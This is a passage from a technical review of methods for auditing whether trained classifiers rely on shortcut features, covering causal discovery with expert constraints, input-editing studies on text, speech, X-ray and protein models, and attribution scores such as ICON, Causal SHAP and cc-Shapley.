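In LIBERTy, a program generates the texts, so every cause is recorded. Toker and colleagues wrote causal models for three tasks: predicting violence against nurses at work, detecting a disease from a patient's description, and screening job applicants. The program draws values for at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into a text in the voice of an invented person. To create a pair of texts, the program changes one concept, updates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again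 with the same person and outline.

Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five language models. They measured the error in the estimated effects, where 0 is perfect, and how often a method correctly ordered two effects by size, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a similar text, judged by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
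| Compare with a text that has similar predicted concepts (better of two versions) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Compare with a similar text, judged by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal activity (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method gets the order wrong about a quarter of the time. The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. On CEBaB, rewriting by a language model did better than comparison with similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because language models imitate human edits well, and CEBaB uses human edits as the standard.

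The benchmark also confirms that training data do not determine what a model relies on. In the violence task, the researchers added up the changes in a model's output probabilities when a nurse's gender changed. This sum averaged 0.74, 1.19 and 1.31 for three models trained on the same texts, compared with a true effect on the outcome of 1.27.

None of the eight methods that Toker and colleagues tested uses causal discovery. An auditor could add FCI, since every text comes with a complete list of concepts, but would first have to change how the pairs are made. When the program changes an applicant's gender, it also updates education and work experience wherever they depend on gender. A model that uses education but not gender would therefore show an effect of gender. That effect is causal, but it is not reliance, which means an effect that remains when the rest of the input is held fixed.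 Similarly, Sani and colleagues propose editing X-rays so that an added effusion also has its natural effects elsewhere in the image.

### A test for constrained causal discovery

An experiment on X-ray classifiers could show whether causal discovery with expert constraints gives correct verdicts, and under what conditions:

1. Add a small text marker to some films. Train 100 networks on films where the marker usually accompanies pneumonia, and 100 on films where it appears at random.
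2. Run every network on new films, each with and without the marker, and compare how often it outputs "pneumonia". Label the network as relying on the marker if the difference is clearly above a limit set in advance, and as ignoring it if the difference is clearly below. Replace networks that fall in between.
3. Audit all the networks on a third set of films, in which the marker accompanies pneumonia. People who do not know the results of step 2 should run the audits.
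4. Repeat the audits with different thresholds, numbers of films, missing columns and shares of false constraints.
5. Count the verdicts separately for the networks that rely on the marker and those that ignore it.

The test is hard enough because the marker and the disease are associated in the third set of films, so a method has to distinguish a network that uses the marker from one whose output is merely associated with it. If the marker appeared at random in those films, it would be independent of the output of any network that ignored it, and a plain correlation test would be enough to identify such a network.

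The constraints should concern only the features, not their links to Ŷ. The researchers also need to know some of the relationships among the features so they can tell which constraints are false. For example, they could invent two hospitals and let each determine the style of its markers.

Three thresholds (0.01, 0.05 and 0.20), three sample sizes (250, 1,000 and 5,000 films), three sets of columns and three shares of false constraints (none, 10% and 30%) make 81 combinations, so auditing 200 networks under each would take 16,200 audits. The sets of columns could be the full table, the table without a feature that the networks use, and the table without a feature that only helps orient the edges, as horizontal bars do in the simulation. Robeer and colleagues ran FCI on 13 features and about 5,000 cases in an average of 2.4 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, all the audits would take about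 11 hours, which is less time than training the networks would take.

The results for one combination might look like this. All the numbers are invented:

| Verdict on the marker | Networks that rely on it | Networks that ignore it | Share of these verdicts given to networks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| Possible cause | 45 | 36 | 56% |
| Associated through a latent common cause | 10 | 35 | 22% |
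| Irrelevant | 15 | 25 | 38% |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The audit wrongly clears 25 of the 100 networks that rely on the marker. The number of false alarms depends on whether the auditor counts "possible cause" as an alarm. If only "cause" counts, the audit detects 30 of the 100 shortcuts and raises 4 false alarms. If "possible cause" counts too, it detects 75 and raises 40 false alarms. A single accuracy figure would hide this choice, as well as the fact that "possible cause" is nearly uninformative here. Of the networks with that verdict, 56% rely on the marker, compared with 50% of all networks.

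The last column would change if shortcuts were less common. If only one network in ten relied on its marker, the same audit would be right about 45% of the time when it called the marker a cause. Researchers should therefore report the counts for each group, so that an auditor can recalculate the figure when shortcuts are more or less common. With 100 networks in a group, four false alarms are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%.

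The same networks should also be audited using FCI without the experts' constraints and using the Jena group's test, which holds the true label fixed. That test takes far less work, so the graph would justify the extra work only if it produced fewer false alarms without missing more shortcuts. The constraints would be worthwhile if they turned "possible cause" into correct definite verdicts, and if they still helped when a realistic share of them were false.

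No published study appears to have done this. Sani and colleagues tested their method on one simulated problem, with one network and one missing feature. Bolaños and colleagues measured what each classifier had learned, but audited the classifiers by other means. The experiments on mistaken experts did not include a trained model's predictions.

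## When is it better to change the input and watch the model?

A trained model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes its predictions. Anyone who can run the model can test this directly by running it on a case, changing the feature, running it again and comparing the two predictions. Inferring reliance from a table of past cases therefore seems roundabout.

In the simulation of bars, circles and rectangles, changing the images would work much better than FCI, which could identify vertical bars only as a "possible cause", however many images it had. If the network follows the ideal rule, adding a vertical bar to images without one changes the prediction in the half that also lack a circle, and adding a rectangle never changes it. If an auditor added rectangles to 300 images and no prediction changed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true share of affected images is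 below about 1%. FCI needed about 14,000 images just to detect the association between rectangles and the prediction reliably. The experiment also does not assume faithfulness, and an unrecorded common cause cannot explain a change that the auditor made.

### When editing is difficult

Some features cannot be edited on their own. For example, nobody can change only the patient's age in an X-ray, because age shows in the bones, heart and lungs. Software that erases a chest drain may leave a smooth patch, and the model may respond to the patch. An edited X-ray may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's response is weak evidence of how it behaves on real patients.

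Some auditors cannot run the model. A hospital may have only the predictions in its patient records, or the developer may have replaced the model after it made them. Causal discovery can still use these predictions if somebody can describe the features of each case.

### What the edit leaves unchanged

Text is easier to edit than X-rays, and *UNMASK* compares a statistical screen with edits on the same classifiers. These classifiers, built on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A newer language model generated 625 surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, each as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers removed duplicates, tested which patterns correlated with a label, and kept ten. For both classifiers, all ten passed the check described earlier, which uses examples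 whose true label differs from the one the pattern predicts.

GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked the meaning. A pattern counted as used if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label, by more than three percentage points. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An auditor using only the screen would apparently have wrongly flagged four patterns for RoBERTa.

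One of those four is doubtful. It combines words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. It had the strongest association of all ten with its label. It failed the test for both classifiers, although its reported average shift was 7.4 points, about as large as some of the confirmed effects. Only 1% of the contradictions contain this pattern, so the test may have had too few cases.

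In a sample of 100 edits, six changed the correct label. If a classifier completely reversed a confident prediction in each of those six cases, they alone would lower the average probability by six points. Faulty edits could therefore account for most of the smallest confirmed effect, which was 6.7 points, but they could hardly explain the largest, which was 15 points for word overlap between the sentences.

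By default, the method removes all the patterns in an example together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. In a second test, on online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten selected patterns had a significant effect when removed together. When the researchers removed them one at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

In film reviews, removing words such as "superb" had almost no effect, and none of 13 patterns passed. The researchers conclude that the classifier does not exploit these words. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so other praise had to remain or replace "superb". The result shows that the classifier does not depend on those particular words, but it does not show whether words of praise in general drive its predictions.

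### Adding a false cue or hiding a real one

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of synthetic speech by editing recordings. In the standard training data, real and fake clips differ in how much silence surrounds the voice, so a detector can score well by measuring silence. The researchers added four seconds of silence or noise at either end, filtered out bands of frequencies, added background noise and changed the volume.

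Their argument for adding silence is that a speech synthesiser leaves its traces in the voice itself. Silence before the voice cannot remove those traces, so a detector that relies on them should do as well as before. The table compares two detectors on the 2019 benchmark. The cost combines missed fakes and false alarms, with 0 for a perfect detector, and the values after editing follow from the published relative changes:

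| Detector | Cost on unedited clips | Silence added before fakes | Silence added before all clips | Frequencies below 2 kHz removed from all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.004 | about 0.26 | about 0.26 | about 0.14 |
| Trained with silence trimming and other alterations | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.83 |

The first detector clearly relies on silence. Its cost rose more than 60-fold, while the second detector's rose by about half, but these ratios exaggerate the difference because the first detector's cost started so close to zero. In absolute terms, the first detector's cost rose by about 0.26 and the second's by 0.10. Even with silence added to the fakes, the first detector did slightly better than the second. Rubio and colleagues describe detectors trained with trimming as fully decoupled from the shortcut, which seems too strong given the second detector's increase of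 0.10.

The four seconds of added silence do not seem to have pushed the voice out of the part of the clip the detectors process, even though that part is only about four seconds long. On the 2021 benchmark, adding silence to the front of every clip reduced the first detector's cost by a fifth, which would be very unlikely if it had no voice left to analyse.

Removing the low frequencies made every detector perform worse, but this is not evidence of a shortcut, because that band contains much of the voice and probably many of the traces that a good detector should use. Rubio and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a loss of legitimate evidence. Blurring a whole X-ray would also remove legitimate evidence, so covering the corner is a better test for reliance on text markers.

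### Comparing an edit with a control

Almost any edit to the input will change a model's output a little, so an auditor needs to know how much change to expect from an irrelevant edit. DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swap with swaps of random patches. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into an audit of three models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein.

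A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a drug usually attaches to a small part of it called the binding pocket. The researchers altered amino acids in the pocket and, as a control, the same number elsewhere. For each pair of drug and protein, they took the median change in the model's output over the pocket edits, m₁, and over the control edits, m₂. The score is

|m₁| / (|m₁| + |m₂|),

which is 0.5 if both have the same effect and higher if the pocket matters more. There were two kinds of edit. Masking replaces an amino acid with a placeholder, and substitution replaces it with a chemically similar one.

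| Model | AUROC | Score, all edits | Score, masking | Score, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The most accurate model did not have the highest score, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model used the pocket. TAPB ranked first with both masking and substitution, but it scored above 0.5 only with substitution. An auditor who used only masking would have concluded that all three models respond more to the rest of the protein than to the pocket.

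The control edits are also spaced differently from the pocket edits. In the pocket, 92% of the altered positions were next to another altered position, compared with 20% in the control. DeepDTA and DeepConvDTI process the chain in short overlapping segments, so scattered edits disturb more segments than clustered ones. That could lower the models' scores even if they used the pocket. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest controls with the same spacing.

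The score can also be low when the model responds strongly. If five pocket edits change the output by −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3, their median is 0, and so is the score if the median effect of the control edits is not 0. Finally, the audit covers only 208 of the 379 proteins in the test data. Of the rest, 58 had no recorded pocket, and the researchers could not match the whole pocket to the sequence for the other 113.

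### Estimating an effect without an edit

An expert's causal graph can sometimes replace the experiment. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, start from a graph of how an image comes about. In photography, for example, the light affects the exposure time and the sensitivity of the sensor, and all three affect how blurred or grainy the picture is. The aim is to estimate how much a network's accuracy M would change if a factor V had a different value:

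E[M | do(V = b)] − E[M | do(V = a)].

The graph determines which other factors the auditor must hold fixed. A random forest then learns to predict, from V and those factors, whether the network classifies an image correctly. To estimate V's effect, the auditor runs the forest on every case twice, once with V = a and once with V = b, and averages the difference between the two predictions. This doesn't require editing any images or running the network again.

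To check the method, Drenkow and colleagues distorted photographs with blur, noise and similar faults, combined according to ten random graphs of five factors each. They found the true effects by setting one factor, generating new images and running three networks on them. On average, an increase in one distortion lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and the method's estimates were off by less than one point.

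The method also tolerated mistakes in the graph. Removing up to four true links increased the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding up to four false ones increased it by less than 0.05. Missing links matter more because they can hide a common cause that the auditor should have held fixed. But a graph of five factors with a 50% chance of a link between each pair has only about five links on average, so removing four deletes most of it. The small increase in error suggests that common causes mattered little in these simulations, and mistakes in the graph may do more harm with real photographs.

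The method has other limits for auditing shortcuts. It usually requires a record of every important common cause, which FCI does not. It also measures accuracy, so it would show no effect for a text marker that the model relies on if the marker corrects as many predictions as it spoils. An auditor could use the prediction itself as M, but the estimate would still include indirect effects, which do not count as reliance.

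### Looking inside the network

An auditor who can see a network's internal activity can use ICON, the method that identified sex as a shortcut in a classifier of binge drinkers. Rane and colleagues tested it on simulated images for which they could calculate each feature's true share of the variation in a layer's activity. ICON's error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the final output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15), so an auditor interested only in the output may not need internal access.

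A feature can be associated with the label in the audit data even if the model ignores it, a problem that also affects causal discovery. In a test on skin-lesion images, researchers added the outline of a microscope lens to images of melanoma and audited a network trained without the outline, which therefore could not have learned it as a shortcut. As the correlation between the outline and melanoma in the audit data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON never attributed more than 1% to the outline in the last two layers. A linear probe, which tests whether a feature can be read from a layer, attributed up to 12%. In networks trained on images with the outline, ICON's figure rose to 43% as the outline became more common among the melanomas.

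Comparing layers helps to distinguish what a network encodes from what it uses. The early layers encoded the outline whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. In the network that had not learned the shortcut, this encoding faded several layers before the output, while in the other it remained.

Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's results with other tests. For the binge-drinking classifier, they trained a new network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result for sex, although the smaller sample may account for part of the drop. For the network that estimates age, a conditional independence test detected dependence on three features. ICON had ranked the same three highest after age, but had attributed less than 1% to each.

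ICON assumes that the network encodes features linearly. The unexplained share includes the influence of any feature that is encoded nonlinearly or missing from the list. In the age network, this share was 22% at the output, and ICON could not determine whether nonlinear encoding or missing features were responsible.

### Scores that do not measure reliance

Some methods meant to separate causal from spurious features in a trained model measure something other than reliance. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's sensitivity to a feature across environments, such as hospitals. Its method replaces the feature's value in each case with one drawn from a reference hospital, reruns the model and averages the absolute change in output for each of the other hospitals. The *normalised sensitivity ratio* is the variance of these averages divided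 by the square of their mean. A ratio of zero marks the feature as causal, and a larger one marks it as spurious.

For a linear model, the ratio does not depend on how much weight the model gives the feature. Suppose the replacement changes a feature by an average of 1, 2 and 3 units at three hospitals, and the model multiplies the feature by w. The output then changes by an average of w, 2w and 3w. The variance of these changes is 2w²/3 and the square of their mean is 4w², so the ratio is 1/6 for any nonzero w. The ratio therefore measures how much the feature's distribution differs between hospitals.

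Vlontzos and colleagues accept that the method works only if spurious features shift between environments and causal ones do not. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a legitimate sign of disease will look spurious. A shortcut that is equally common everywhere will look causal. The method also needs at least three environments, and it fails if the others all differ from the reference environment by the same amount.

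In simulations that met these conditions, the ratio separated the two groups perfectly, but it did less well on real data. For bicycle rentals, the researchers used subject knowledge to classify eight of 12 features as causal. On average, 75% of the seven features that the method ranked as most causal were among those eight, compared with 67% for a random order. On wine data, the best version of the method reached 57%, compared with 55% for a random order.

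*Causal SHAP* can completely hide a shortcut. It multiplies each feature's SHAP value by a weight that depends on the feature's causal effect on the true outcome. A feature with no causal path to the outcome therefore gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it. In one simulated dataset, smoking and stress cause both lung cancer and coffee drinking. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it 0. Zero correctly describes coffee's effect on cancer, but coffee would also get zero if the model used it to predict cancer. Since the scores must add up to the prediction, the method would reassign coffee's contribution to smoking and stress. In an X-ray audit, text markers would disappear from the explanation in the same way.

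Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, correct a different error, which arises from colliders. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

With ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes because it offers another explanation for high glucose. A reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against the disease. The new version calculates what a feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. This removes the false association, and breakfast gets a value of zero.

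Yet an accurate model of diabetes would rely heavily on breakfast. Suppose the noise in the formula has a standard deviation of 10 and 15% of patients have diabetes. A patient with a glucose reading of 130 then has a 97% chance of diabetes after eating 30 grams of carbohydrates, but less than a 0.1% chance after eating 100 grams. Changing only the breakfast entry would therefore reverse the model's prediction. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero, which describes how breakfast relates to diabetes, that the model ignores breakfast.

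Martin and Haufe also assume that the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes. For each feature, their calculation considers every combination of the other features, so the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. A table with 20 features requires 524,288 combinations per feature.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | What it tells the auditor | How it can fail |
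|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to text or sound (*UNMASK*, Rubio and colleagues) | Can run it | A way to edit the feature | Whether the edit changes predictions or errors | The edit changes something else or hides legitimate evidence |
| Edits with a matched control (Tarantino and colleagues) | Can run it | Knowledge of which parts of the input should matter | Whether those parts matter more than others | The control differs in some other way |
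| Expert graph and recorded cases (Drenkow and colleagues) | Logged predictions | Recorded factors, true labels, a full causal graph | The size of a factor's effect on accuracy | An important common cause is missing |
| ICON (Rane and colleagues) | Internal activity | A few hundred cases with features and true labels | Each feature's share of a layer's variation | Nonlinear encoding, closely related features |
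| Normalised sensitivity ratio (Vlontzos and colleagues) | Can run it | At least three environments | Which features the model uses differ between environments | Legitimate features shift, or shortcuts do not |
| *Causal SHAP* | Can run it | Recorded features and outcomes, from which PC learns a graph | Credit for features that cause the outcome | Gives zero to shortcuts that do not cause the outcome |
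| cc-Shapley (Martin and Haufe) | None | Recorded features and outcomes, a causal graph | What features reveal about the outcome | Gives zero to features that an accurate model uses |
| FCI with expert constraints | Logged predictions | Recorded features, partial causal knowledge | Possible causes and signs of missing features | Wrong tests, wrong constraints, unresolved edges |

If an auditor can run the model and edit the feature cleanly, editing is better. Constrained causal discovery is most useful when either of these is impossible. It can also point to an unlisted feature that edits to the listed ones would miss. Adding rectangles to the simulated images would show that the network ignores them, but only the edge R ↔ Ŷ gives the auditor a reason to look for circles.

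When edits are possible but take a lot of work, causal discovery can help choose which to make. Testing 30 features on 300 X-rays each would take 9,000 edits, which is too many if a radiologist has to check each one. The auditor could begin with the features that FCI marks as causes or possible causes. A larger α than usual makes sense here, because an edit can expose a false alarm, but a feature that the algorithm drops would normally go untested. Editing a few of the dropped features as well would show how often the algorithm wrongly drops one.

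The results of the edits can then serve as constraints, because they are tested claims about the model. In the simulation without horizontal bars, four graphs remained even after an expert correctly stated that vertical bars and rectangles do not influence each other. Adding each shape to some images and running the network again would leave only one graph, with V → Ŷ and R ↔ Ŷ. The auditor would then know that the network uses vertical bars and ignores rectangles, and that the table lacks at least one feature.
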